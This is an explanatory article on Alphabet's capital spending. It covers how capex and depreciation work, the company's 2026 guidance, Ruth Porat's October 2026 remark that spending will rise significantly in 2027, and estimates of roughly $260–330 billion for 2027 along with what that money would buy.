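# Alphabet's October 2026 statement that capital spending will rise significantly in 2027

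## What is capital expenditure, and how did Alphabet's reach about $200 billion a year?

Alphabet Inc. is the parent company of Google, YouTube, the cloud-computing business Google Cloud and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Its 2025 revenue was $403 billion, mostly from advertising. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the four "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest fleets of data centers. On 12 October 2026 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said the company expects its capital expenditures to "increase significantly" in 2027. These expenditures were already on course to reach $195–205 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure and about six times that of 2023.

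Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and machines. Wages and electricity bills are not capex, because the company uses the labor and power around the time it pays for them. Alphabet's accounts list capex as "purchases of property and equipment". Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025 to the US securities regulator, divides these purchases into offices, the smaller group, and technical infrastructure, which covers servers, networking equipment and data centers. The growth in capex in recent years comes from technical infrastructure.

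Capex is narrower than "what Alphabet spends on AI", so the figures below leave out some large sums. When Alphabet buys a whole company, it records the price as an acquisition. When it rents a data center, it usually pays over many years, and at the end of 2025 it had signed leases worth $58.5 billion, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. It also had $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, which are contractual promises to buy in future. These cover energy and content licenses as well as equipment, and an equipment order becomes capex only when Alphabet pays for it. Google also designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it uses itself, rents out through its cloud and, since 2026, sells. A TPU waiting for a buyer counts as inventory.

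### One server in the accounts

If a company pays $60,000 for a server that it expects to use for six years, it spends the cash immediately but records the cost in its profit-and-loss account as an expense of $10,000 a year over that period. This expense is called depreciation.

Now suppose that customers who use the server pay enough to leave $25,000 a year after electricity and staff. That $25,000 is operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in before capex. Free cash flow is what remains once capex comes off:

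free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex

The server's free cash flow is minus $35,000 in the first year ($25,000 − $60,000) and plus $25,000 in each of the next five. Its profit before tax is $15,000 every year ($25,000 less $10,000 of depreciation). Both measures total $90,000 over the six years and differ only in timing.

If the company keeps buying servers, its profit can rise while its cash falls. Suppose it adds two more at the start of the second year. It now owns three, and its profit triples to $45,000. But it receives $75,000 from customers and spends $120,000 on the new servers, so its free cash flow is minus $45,000 and it has less cash than before.

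Alphabet's recent accounts show a similar pattern. In the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow was $45.8 billion and capex was $35.7 billion, leaving free cash flow of $10.1 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). In the third quarter, operating cash flow was $42.3 billion and capex was $51.4 billion, so free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion, according to Alphabet's results as reported in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Operating income still rose 30% on the year before. The server example explains only part of this, since operating cash flow also fell by 13%, largely because more cash was tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items.

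Depreciation lags even further behind spending than the example suggests. Alphabet starts to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use, and a data center can take years to complete, from buying the land to constructing the building and installing the servers. In 2025 the company spent $91.4 billion on capex and recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026 depreciation was $8.4 billion, up 49% in a year but still less than a sixth of the $51.4 billion spent on capex in the same three months. Most of what Alphabet has paid for since 2025 has therefore not yet reduced its profit.

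 Put as a single figure, third-quarter depreciation came to about 16% of third-quarter capex.

Alphabet also estimates the useful life, based on how past equipment has performed, how fast it expects technology to advance and where it plans to deploy the machines. If the $60,000 server is worthless after four years, the company will have recorded only $40,000 of its cost as an expense and must record the other $20,000 as a loss.

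Return on invested capital and backlog also come up whenever Alphabet defends its spending. Return on invested capital is yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested to earn it. The server's return is 25%, measured before tax and on its original cost. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but that Alphabet has not yet recognized, usually because it has not yet delivered the service. Google Cloud's backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025 and $462 billion three months later, when it included sales of TPU hardware for the first time. Alphabet expected to recognize just over half of the $462 billion within 24 months. The backlog is large for a business that took in $20 billion in the quarter, but it is revenue, not profit, and Alphabet has to build and run the machines before it can collect the money.

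### Who speaks for Alphabet on money

Guidance is a company's public forecast of a figure, such as a year's capex. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, officially gives the capex range and explains any changes on the quarterly call with analysts. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, sometimes gives the number too. Each call opens with a warning that actual results could differ materially and that Alphabet accepts no obligation to update its forecasts, though it has often updated the one for capex.

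Porat held Ashkenazi's job from 2015 until 2024. She is still one of the company's most senior executives, as president and chief investment officer, and investors have been interpreting her remarks for years. But she did not speak on the February or April 2026 calls, and her remarks at other events do not replace the spending range Ashkenazi gives.

Alphabet has only partly disclosed how it sets the range. On the February call, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked Ashkenazi whether she works toward a target for operating income or free cash flow. She named no target, but said Alphabet collects investment requests from its divisions and customers, estimates what each could yield in the near and long term, settles on a total, and divides it among the divisions. She said the company also considers cash flow and the health of its balance sheet when setting the total, and reassesses during the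 year as conditions change.

### From $32 billion to $200 billion

The yearly figures show how recent the climb is.

| Year | Capex | Change on previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | +63% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | +74% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $195–205 billion | +113% to +124% |

Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was 22% above its first forecast. The company began the year expecting to spend $75 billion and raised the figure to $85 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai*, a news report on that quarter's results. It raised the forecast again in October. Anyone reading the 2026 guidance therefore had reason to expect that its first range might also rise.

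Quarter by quarter, the rise has not paused:

| Quarter | Capex | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $23.95 billion | +7% | +83% |
| Q4 2025 | $27.85 billion | +16% | +95% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.67 billion | +28% | +107% |
| Q2 2026 | $44.92 billion | +26% | +100% |
| Q3 2026 | $51.36 billion | +14% | +114% |

Capital spending in the last of these quarters nearly matched the total for 2024. By Rijo's calculation, it equaled 40% of the quarter's revenue, up from 23% a year earlier.

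Alphabet gave its first guidance for 2026 on 4 February, in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), forecasting capital expenditure of $175–185 billion, roughly double what it spent in 2025. Ashkenazi said the money would go to computing for Google DeepMind's most advanced models, for Google's consumer and advertising products and for cloud customers, with some for ventures such as the self-driving company Waymo. She expected spending to increase over the year. The annual report gave no figure for this rough doubling, saying only that Alphabet expected to "significantly increase" its investment relative to 2025.

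The February number reflected a shortage of computing capacity. Alphabet could not supply all the computing that customers and its own teams asked for. Pichai expected the shortage to last through 2026 whatever the company spent, because the capacity available in any year depends on what it ordered and built in earlier years. In April he said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Alphabet had been able to meet demand. This is a real argument for spending more, but it comes from the company selling the computing, and a shortage today is weaker evidence about demand in the years when the new data centers will be running.

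On 29 April Alphabet raised the range by $5 billion, to $180–190 billion, because the forecast now included investment related to Intersect, a developer of data centers and energy infrastructure whose purchase it had completed in March. The extra capex probably covers what Intersect's projects will cost to build, not the $4.8 billion in cash that Alphabet had agreed to pay for the company (it also took on Intersect's debt). Although the amounts are similar, the price of an acquisition has its own line in the accounts. Either way, the April increase is weak evidence that Alphabet had become more ambitious in its existing business. Stronger evidence came on the same call, when Ashkenazi first said that capex would rise significantly again in 2027.

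On 22 July, Alphabet raised its spending range by $15 billion to $195–205 billion, the third range it had given (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026; S&P Global, 2026). Alphabet attributed the increase to faster delivery of capacity. Ashkenazi had warned in February that the availability of supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all shift the reported figure. Equipment that arrives early also has to be paid for early, so some of the July increase may be money that Alphabet would otherwise have spent in 2027, and some may be additional spending overall.

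Alphabet kept its full-year spending range unchanged when it reported third-quarter results on 28 October. It had spent $132 billion in nine months, so it would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to finish the year within the range. Reaching the bottom of the range would take a 23% rise on the third quarter, a little slower than the pace of the first half of the year, while reaching the top would take 42%, a larger increase than in any of the five quarters above.

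## What did Porat say in October 2026, and was it new?

Alyson Shontell, editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, interviewed Porat on 12 October at the magazine's Most Powerful Women Summit in Santa Barbara, California, sixteen days before those third-quarter results. Porat said capital spending would rise in 2027, as Ashkenazi had already told investors in April and July, and neither of them gave an amount.

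### Her words and *Fortune*'s

The fullest account from the day is Lake (2026), *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*. Porat said that Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" in 2027 and that it remains "capacity constrained", or short of computing, as Pichai had predicted in February. Lake quotes only those four words of the two remarks and paraphrases the rest. In a longer quotation, Porat gives her reasoning: demand for computing from businesses, governments and across Google's own platform "suggests that we're in the buildout here now".

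Shontell pressed her on how far along the industry is and whether spending is at its peak. Porat answered that Alphabet sees "an opportunity that extends for quite some time". Five days later, in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, Shontell (2026) repeated the quotation and paraphrased Porat as saying that the buildout was still in its early phases relative to the economic value Alphabet thinks AI can eventually create.

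Porat answered Shontell's question about spending by talking about an opportunity. A company can keep earning for years from data centers it has already built while spending less on new ones, so her answer is compatible with Alphabet's capex peaking in 2027, in 2030 or later. She ruled out only 2026 as the peak, by saying earlier that spending would be higher in 2027.

The two *Fortune* articles also differ on the main phrase. Lake used "increase significantly", while Shontell wrote that Porat confirmed Alphabet intends to spend "significantly more" in 2027. Porat may have used both phrases, or Shontell may have condensed what she heard. "Increase significantly" is safer to quote because Lake published it the same evening and it nearly matches Alphabet's wording in April. "Intends" sounds a little firmer than "expects", but it is Shontell's word and is outside the quotation marks.

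The one-line summary that *Fortune* attached to Shontell's article distorts Porat's words more badly. It quotes her as calling it "illogical to say we're in a capacity-constrained position", as if she were denying the shortage, and omits the rest of her point. She was replying to a warning from the investment bank Jefferies about wasted AI investment. She said it was illogical to accept that strong demand has left Alphabet short of capacity and still maintain that it cannot earn a return.

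Porat also gave a reason for spending that doesn't depend on the shortage. "You must invest for long-term growth," she said. "By the time you need it, it's too late." This is a case for building before customers ask, rather than building for customers who are already waiting. It fits 2027 better than the shortage does, because much of what Alphabet pays for that year will not run until later, but nobody can check the argument in advance.

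### The statements before hers

| Date | Speaker and occasion | On 2027 capex | Guidance for 2026 at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 April | Ashkenazi, first-quarter call | Will "significantly increase compared to 2026"; number to follow on a later call | $180–190 billion |
| 22 July | Ashkenazi, second-quarter call | Expected to rise further | $195–205 billion |
| 12 October | Porat, *Fortune* summit | Will "increase significantly" | $195–205 billion |
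| 28 October | Ashkenazi, third-quarter call | Expectation repeated; more detail to follow | $195–205 billion |

In April Ashkenazi attributed the 2027 increase to the quarter's results, which she said had reinforced Alphabet's conviction to invest. JP Morgan analyst Douglas Anmuth pointed out that she had not quantified the increase and asked whether the current path of spending could serve a cloud backlog that had nearly doubled in three months. She replied that Alphabet had raised capex every year for several years to meet demand, and that growth in search and cloud was evidence of the return. She promised "more clarity in a future earnings call" on the amount, according to Alphabet's transcript.

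She repeated the expectation on the July call where she raised the 2026 range. S&P Global's summary was that she expected spending to increase further in 2027 as Alphabet expands its AI computing capacity.

Alphabet's wording barely changed between April and October, but its forecast for 2026 spending rose. In April, "compared to 2026" meant compared with a range whose midpoint was $185 billion, and by October the midpoint was $200 billion. If "significantly" meant 25%, purely for illustration, the April statement would have implied about $231 billion in 2027 and the October statement $250 billion. Any spending that Alphabet had moved from 2027 into 2026 would have made a large rise even harder to reach. Alphabet kept nearly the same wording anyway, which suggests its plans for 2027 had grown, or at least had not shrunk.

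### What the remark added

*Fortune*'s own journalists did not present the 2027 forecast as news. Lake wrote that Porat "reiterated" the plan, and Shontell that she "confirmed" it.

Still, the October confirmation was informative. Alphabet's shares had fallen more than 6% the day after it raised its 2026 capex range in July, and its free cash flow in the second quarter had been negative for the first time since it went public. If the company had been preparing to cut back, Porat could have talked about discipline or flexibility, or avoided the subject. Instead, she repeated the forecast and defended it. This is decent evidence of what senior management was thinking in mid-October, but weaker evidence of the final budget. Ashkenazi is responsible for giving the capex range, and Porat was again not among the speakers the head of investor relations introduced on the July call, according to *Q2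 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Porat's present job covers Alphabet's investment funds, its real estate and its ventures outside Google.

Porat's remark about an opportunity lasting "for quite some time" went a little beyond the April statement, which concerned a single year, but it is too vague to use in a forecast. An analyst modeling Alphabet's cash flow would have needed an amount or a range for 2027, and preferably a split between servers and buildings, or between Google's own products and its cloud customers. Porat gave none of these, and she did not say which year spending would peak.

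### Why executives repeat guidance at conferences

If Porat had a number in mind, US securities law gave her a good reason not to disclose it. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, is meant to stop companies from giving important news to favored investors first. It applies when a company, or a senior official speaking for it, gives material information that is not yet public to market professionals such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who could be expected to trade on it. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important in deciding whether to buy or sell.

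If the disclosure is deliberate, the company must publish the information at the same time, through a filing with the Commission or another method that reaches the public broadly. If it is accidental, the company must publish promptly after a senior official learns of it, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

Speaking to a journalist does not trigger the rule by itself, because reporters are not on its list of recipients. But an audience of senior businesspeople very probably includes some Alphabet shareholders, and a first figure for 2027 would almost certainly have been material, given the market's reaction in July to results that included a $15 billion change in the 2026 range. An executive with a new figure would normally save it for an earnings call or a filing, and one without a new figure has good reason to stay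 close to the published wording.

Even confirming an old forecast in private carries some risk, because the Commission's staff advise companies that it can convey new information, depending on how much time has passed and what has happened since. Their example is a company that confirms its earnings forecast near the end of a quarter, which hints at how the quarter actually went. Porat spoke 82 days after the July call and twelve days after the third quarter had closed, so listeners did learn that the plan was still in place after the summer. But a vague statement about the following year reveals much less than a late confirmation of quarterly earnings, and *Fortune* published her remark within hours.

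The small differences in phrasing matter even less. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Commission's case against Siebel Systems, a software company whose finance chief had privately described its business to investors in words that differed somewhat from its public statements. The judge held that Regulation FD does not limit executives to repeating public statements word for word. By that standard, "increase significantly", "significantly increase" and "significantly more" are the same disclosure.

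None of these statements obliges Alphabet to spend the money. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields companies from shareholder lawsuits over most forecasts that turn out wrong. A company can qualify by labeling a statement as a forecast and attaching a meaningful warning, which is why Alphabet's earnings calls open with one. Interviews at summits rarely open with a warning, but the Act also protects a speaker who gives none, unless shareholders can prove she knew the forecast was false when she made it. The Act does not require companies to update their forecasts.

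Alphabet could therefore announce a 2027 budget no larger than this year's without breaking any legally enforceable promise, and after July some shareholders might welcome it. Its contracts for equipment, energy and data-center leases bind it much more tightly than anything Porat or Ashkenazi has said. Its record also suggests that spending will rise. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on the February results, recalled that Alphabet had announced a "significant increase" for 2026 the previous October, again without an amount. Its first range for 2026 was about double what it had spent in 2025. Alphabet has thus used "significant" for a very large increase, though one precedent doesn't establish what the word means this time.

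### 28 October and after

Two news reports from the evening of the third-quarter results gave figures for 2027 capex. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* that Ashkenazi "reiterated" plans for capex to exceed $300 billion. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that capex was expected to be $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, but did not say who expected this.

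Wheatley is probably mistaken that Alphabet has set a minimum of $300 billion for 2027, which would be 50% above the midpoint of its 2026 range. Ashkenazi could only reiterate a figure that Alphabet had given before, and there is no sign that it had. She put off the question in April, S&P Global's July summary mentions only a further increase, and Porat named no amount sixteen days before the call. Gerut's account of the same call also has Ashkenazi saying that more details on capex would come in the fourth quarter, which suggests that Alphabet had yet to give a figure. A first official figure of that size would also have been among the biggest news of the evening, yet both journalists mention it in passing, well below their headlines. Most likely, $300 billion was an estimate already circulating among analysts, and Wheatley attributed it to the company.

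"In the fourth quarter" could mean before the end of December or on the call about fourth-quarter results. The second is more likely, because Alphabet gave its first capital spending range for 2026 on the fourth-quarter call, on 4 February.

Alphabet does not appear to have given a range for 2027 by early December. Alphabet (2026) held another call for investors, on AI responsibility and its energy strategy for data centers, in a transcript headed 12 November. Its experts on the call were David Bledin, a vice president for trust and safety, and Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of energy and power, neither of whom sets the capex guidance. If Alphabet keeps to its usual calendar, Ashkenazi will give the first official number for 2027 in early February.

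## How large could Alphabet's 2027 spending be?

Alphabet plans to say more about what it means by "significantly" on its fourth-quarter earnings call, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Until then, the best guides are the company's current pace of spending, its use of nearly the same phrase a year ago, and analysts' forecasts. Together they suggest spending of roughly $260–330 billion in 2027, 30–65% above the $200 billion midpoint of the 2026 range.

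### The pace at the end of 2026

To finish 2026 within its range of $195–205 billion, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that pace would total $252–292 billion. The lower figure is 29% above the bottom of the 2026 range, and the higher one is 43% above the top. At the midpoint, Alphabet would spend $68 billion in the fourth quarter and $272 billion in 2027, a rise of 36%. Annual spending would rise this much even if quarterly spending stayed flat throughout 2027, because 2026 started low, with $35.7 billion in the first quarter.

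Almost all of it depends on the fourth quarter, which Alphabet has not yet reported. Four quarters of spending at the third quarter's level would total $205 billion, just 3% above the midpoint of the 2026 guidance. There are decent reasons to expect the fourth quarter to be as large as the guidance requires. Ashkenazi kept the range unchanged in late October, when she would have known about most of the deliveries due before the new year. Analysts had also believed the range when she first gave it. According to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), they raised their average 2026 forecast by 7.5% after the July results, from $187.8 billion, which puts it at about $202 billion.

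Even if Alphabet spends the money on schedule, one quarter is a poor basis for estimating a whole year's spending, because a few weeks' difference in deliveries can distort it. Suppose Alphabet spends $68 billion in the fourth quarter, but $8 billion of that pays for servers that came in December instead of January. Its underlying pace is then $60 billion a quarter, or $240 billion a year. Since it has already paid $8 billion of the 2027 bill, at a steady pace it would spend $232 billion in 2027, a rise of only 16%. Multiplying the fourth quarter by four would give $272 billion, so every dollar of early delivery makes the estimate five dollars too high.

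The calculation can also be much too low, because it assumes that spending stays at its fourth-quarter level throughout 2027. If spending grew by 4% each quarter from $68 billion, the 2027 total would be $300 billion, and at 7% it would be about $325 billion. The slowest quarterly rise since the middle of 2025 was 7%, and the average over the first three quarters of 2026 was 23%. A year ago, multiplying spending in the last quarter of 2025 by four would have given a forecast of $111 billion for 2026, and Alphabet now plans to spend almost twice that.

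### What "significant" meant a year ago

The "significant increase" that SiliconANGLE recalled from October 2025 became a first range with a midpoint 97% above 2025 spending. The midpoint of the present range is 119% above it. How much this implies for 2027 depends heavily on whether one carries over the percentage or the dollars:

| What repeats in 2027 | Increase over 2025 | Implied 2027 capex |
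| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2026 range, as a percentage | 97% | $394 billion |
| Present 2026 range, as a percentage | 119% | $438 billion |
| First 2026 range, in dollars | $89 billion | $289 billion |
| Present 2026 range, in dollars | $109 billion | $309 billion |

The percentage versions are hard to believe, mainly because of cash. By Rijo's figures, Alphabet's operating cash flow was about $165 billion in 2025, slightly less than the first range for 2026 spending. Operating cash flow was about $180 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, and a budget of $394 billion would be more than twice that. Alphabet could borrow some of the difference, but that would be a different kind of decision from setting the first 2026 range last winter. The dollar versions would require another increase about as large as the last one, which suppliers and lenders have at least seen before.

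Even so, this is a single case, and Alphabet learned a good deal about demand between the October promise and the February range. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion at the end of September 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and $240 billion three months later. Contracts that customers signed after the October promise probably explain part of the size of the February range. If so, the precedent is better evidence of how fast the market moved that autumn than of what Alphabet's executives mean by "significant".

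Earlier increases suggest a lower figure for 2027. Capex rose 63% in 2024, the smallest increase of the last three years if 2026 goes to plan. The same rise in 2027 would bring it to about $325 billion. Alphabet initially planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, and repeating that increase would give about $286 billion. An executive could fairly call any of these increases significant.

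### What analysts expect

Two published forecasts for Alphabet alone date from July, just before the second-quarter results. Deutsche Bank expected capital spending of about $325 billion in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of $250 billion, and $365–370 billion in 2028, according to 李佳's article *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The 2027 forecast is 63% above the midpoint of Alphabet's current range for 2026, and the 2028 forecast implies further growth of only 12–14%.

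The other forecast came from Robert Castellano, president of the research firm The Information Network. He thought Alphabet's 2026 range, then $180–190 billion, was too cautious, because signals from its suppliers and continuing strong demand for cloud computing suggested it would spend more. He expected a new range of $190–200 billion, and Alphabet's was $5 billion higher. For 2027, according to 李佳's paraphrase, he expected Alphabet to keep its language about spending close to $300 billion. Alphabet had given no such figure, so the $300 billion was apparently already being mistaken for the company's own figure three months before the October call.

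The other forecasts cover groups of companies, so they apply to Alphabet only if its spending grows at about the group's rate. The last column of this table assumes that it does.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Companies | Forecast for 2027 | Implied for Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castellano | July | Alphabet | Nearly $300 billion | |
| Deutsche Bank | July | Alphabet | About $325 billion | |
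| Goldman Sachs | September | Five | $1.2 trillion, up by more than half | Over $300 billion |
| TrendForce | 14 October | Nine | Over $1.5 trillion, up 60% | About $320 billion |
| Consensus cited by Jefferies | 5 November | Four | $1.04 trillion, up about 42% | About $285 billion |

Goldman's strategists forecast more than the Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion for the same five companies, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. The electronics market-research firm TrendForce had earlier expected spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to grow 106% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Alphabet's spending should grow slightly faster than the group's in 2026, and may do so again in 2027.

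The only one of these numbers from after Alphabet's third-quarter results is the November consensus of $1.04 trillion cited by the investment bank Jefferies (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The 42% increase comes from comparing it with the four companies' 2026 guidance, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts at $720–740 billion in total. The comparison is rough, partly because Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The November total is lower than September's $1.1 trillion, but it covers one fewer company, so it doesn't show that analysts cut their forecasts after October.

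Spending totals for groups of companies are easily misreported. In early November, Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) applied the bank's forecast to four companies in the headline and to eight in the summary. Eight is far more plausible, since $1.6 trillion from four would be 54% above the consensus for the four largest spenders.

The analyst consensus has a poor record on Alphabet's spending. Shortly before the company gave its first range for 2026, analysts expected $115 billion by one count and $119.5 billion by another, according to *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars*, a post on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. The midpoint of the range was $180 billion. The analysts' forecasts were only 3–7% above the $111 billion Alphabet would have spent in a year at the pace of 2025's last quarter. The $285 billion implied for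 2027 is 5% above the current annual pace. Analysts may be extending the current pace again, in which case their forecast adds little evidence beyond the pace itself.

### The range the evidence supports

Alphabet would spend $252–292 billion in 2027 at the current pace, or $289–309 billion if last year's dollar increase were repeated. Analysts' estimates run from about $285 billion to $325 billion. These ranges overlap around $290 billion, but the best guess should probably be slightly higher, perhaps $300 billion, because forecasts for 2026 based on the pace at the time and the analysts' consensus were both far too low.

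For 2027 spending to fall below $260 billion, Alphabet would have to stop increasing its quarterly spending almost at once, or have moved a good deal of 2027's spending into 2026. Both are possible but hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement that it is short of computing capacity. Spending is more likely to exceed the top of the range, $330 billion. It would do so if it grew by about 8% a quarter, which is slow by 2026 standards. The main reason to doubt that it will is the strain on Alphabet's cash.

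The range Alphabet gives for 2027 in February could be well below what it eventually spends. Alphabet spent 22% more in 2025 than it first forecast, and the midpoint of its 2026 forecast is already 11% above the original midpoint. If 2027 spending followed the same pattern and reached $300 billion, the midpoint of the first range would have been between $246 billion and $270 billion. An opening range such as $255–265 billion would not be very surprising, and it would not refute the forecasts above.

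### What could push spending lower

The most ordinary risk is that buildings and power connections are late. Servers are useless without electricity, so a company whose power connection slips by six months has good reason to delay its servers too. Microsoft just cut its expected spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delays in capacity that other companies were supplying, Fitzgerald reports. Such delays mostly postpone spending. If Alphabet's own deliveries slipped from December to January, some of its 2026 spending would move into 2027.

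A shortage of chips would have a similar effect on the number of machines Alphabet can buy, but sellers would also charge more for each one, so the total bill could rise or fall. Kataria notes that Alphabet is also supplementing its own data centers with more expensive capacity from other cloud providers. Rental fees are generally running costs, so renting more could hold capex down while Alphabet's total spending on computing kept rising.

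Tighter financing could shrink the spending plans themselves. In the report that cited the $1.04 trillion consensus, Jefferies also said that credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments, had widened noticeably and that the cost of insuring against corporate default had risen noticeably too. The bank saw signs that investors were becoming less willing to fund AI projects, and its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause, according to 金融界. A peak in 2026 would contradict what Alphabet has said four times since April. But Wood was writing about the industry, and his argument is a serious reason to doubt the highest estimates for Alphabet, because its cash from operations no longer covers its capital spending.

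### What could push it higher

Part of any increase in 2027 may come from higher component prices rather than more computing, and the capex figure alone won't show how much. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce cites both higher component prices and growing commitments to AI infrastructure as reasons for its forecast. About 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capex is for servers. At that share, a 10% rise in server prices would add about $16 billion to a $272 billion budget without buying any more machines.

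New contracts would lead Alphabet to add capacity. Its backlog jumped last winter just before it gave a spending range far above what analysts expected, and signing another large customer in the next few months could have the same effect. Alphabet's existing commitments also make a sudden stop in spending less likely. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. These fall due over many years and only some will become capex, so they don't translate into a figure for 2027.

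## What will the money buy?

Alphabet put about 60% of its first-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and 40% into data centers and networking equipment, Ashkenazi said in April. The second quarter's split was about the same. If Alphabet spent $300 billion in 2027, the best guess above, the same split would put $180 billion into servers and $120 billion into data centers and networking equipment. At the midpoint of the 2026 range, the amounts would be $120 billion and $80 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because they ignore the small part of capex that goes on offices and the split could change. If servers took 65% of the $300 billion, another $15 billion would shift to them from data centers and networking equipment.

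Alphabet pays for data center buildings before it pays for the servers inside them, so much of its 2026 construction spending makes room for servers it will buy in 2027 and 2028. That is a reason to expect higher server spending regardless of what Porat or Ashkenazi says, though Alphabet could leave a finished hall half empty if demand faded.

### The chips

Much of the cost of an AI server comes from its accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, and from the memory beside them. For accelerators, Alphabet uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips.

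In April Google introduced the eighth generation of the TPU as two chips. TPU 8t is for training, in which thousands of chips work on one model for weeks, constantly exchanging intermediate results. Pichai said it has three times the processing power of Ironwood, the previous generation. TPU 8i is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Each answer has to come quickly and cost little, and the chip often spends longer fetching the model's numbers from memory than calculating with them. Pichai said the 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor. Both figures come from Google, which sells the chips, and Pichai did not tell analysts which models or tasks they were based on.

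The computing needed for training depends mostly on how ambitious Google DeepMind's next model is, while the computing needed for inference grows with use. By April, Google's models were processing more than 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for customers who connect to them directly, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Pichai said that when he divides scarce computing, he starts with what DeepMind needs to train its most advanced models, then considers long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud.

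Google also has to keep buying from Nvidia, because many cloud customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would need to rework it for TPUs. Pichai called GPUs a core part of the company's range and said Google would be among the first to offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. He did not break down spending between TPUs and GPUs.

Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on servers that use its own chip, the TPU, but it still depends on Nvidia's suppliers. Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom, an American chip company, has long helped turn it into a design that can be manufactured. TSMC of Taiwan makes the TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Both kinds of chip need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Only three companies make it in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron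 in the United States. When Google orders more TPUs, it therefore competes with Nvidia for the same production lines.

Suppliers' sales forecasts are a poor guide to Alphabet's 2027 orders because each supplier sells to several hyperscalers, but they are more useful for a sense of scale. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. At that price, $300 billion would pay for five or six gigawatts, each roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alphabet's figure could be well above or below this, because TPUs should cost it less than GPUs, memory has become more expensive since Huang spoke, and some of each year's spending goes toward data halls that open later.

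### Buildings and power

Ashkenazi has told investors that Alphabet builds most of its data centers and leases some. In November 2025 Google said it would invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027, including three new data center campuses. A month earlier it had announced $15 billion over five years for a site at Visakhapatnam in India. Announcements like these mostly describe where some of the money in the capex guidance will go, so adding them to the guidance would count much of that money twice.

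Alphabet's accounts show the lag between paying for assets and using them. Assets not yet in service rose from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $145.3 billion at the end of September, according to the third-quarter filing, as reported in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). These are mostly halls and servers that contractors are still building or installing. The increase of $66.7 billion equals half of Alphabet's capex in those nine months. Some of it may have arrived with the Intersect purchase, and some may be equipment that Alphabet has received but not yet paid for, so the share of spending that is still idle may not be exactly half. The $145.3 billion total equals more than eight months of capex at the third quarter's pace.

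Much of the computing capacity that Alphabet switches on in 2027 will be in data halls it has already spent money on. The 2027 budget will pay for servers in those halls and for starting buildings that won't serve customers until 2028 or later.

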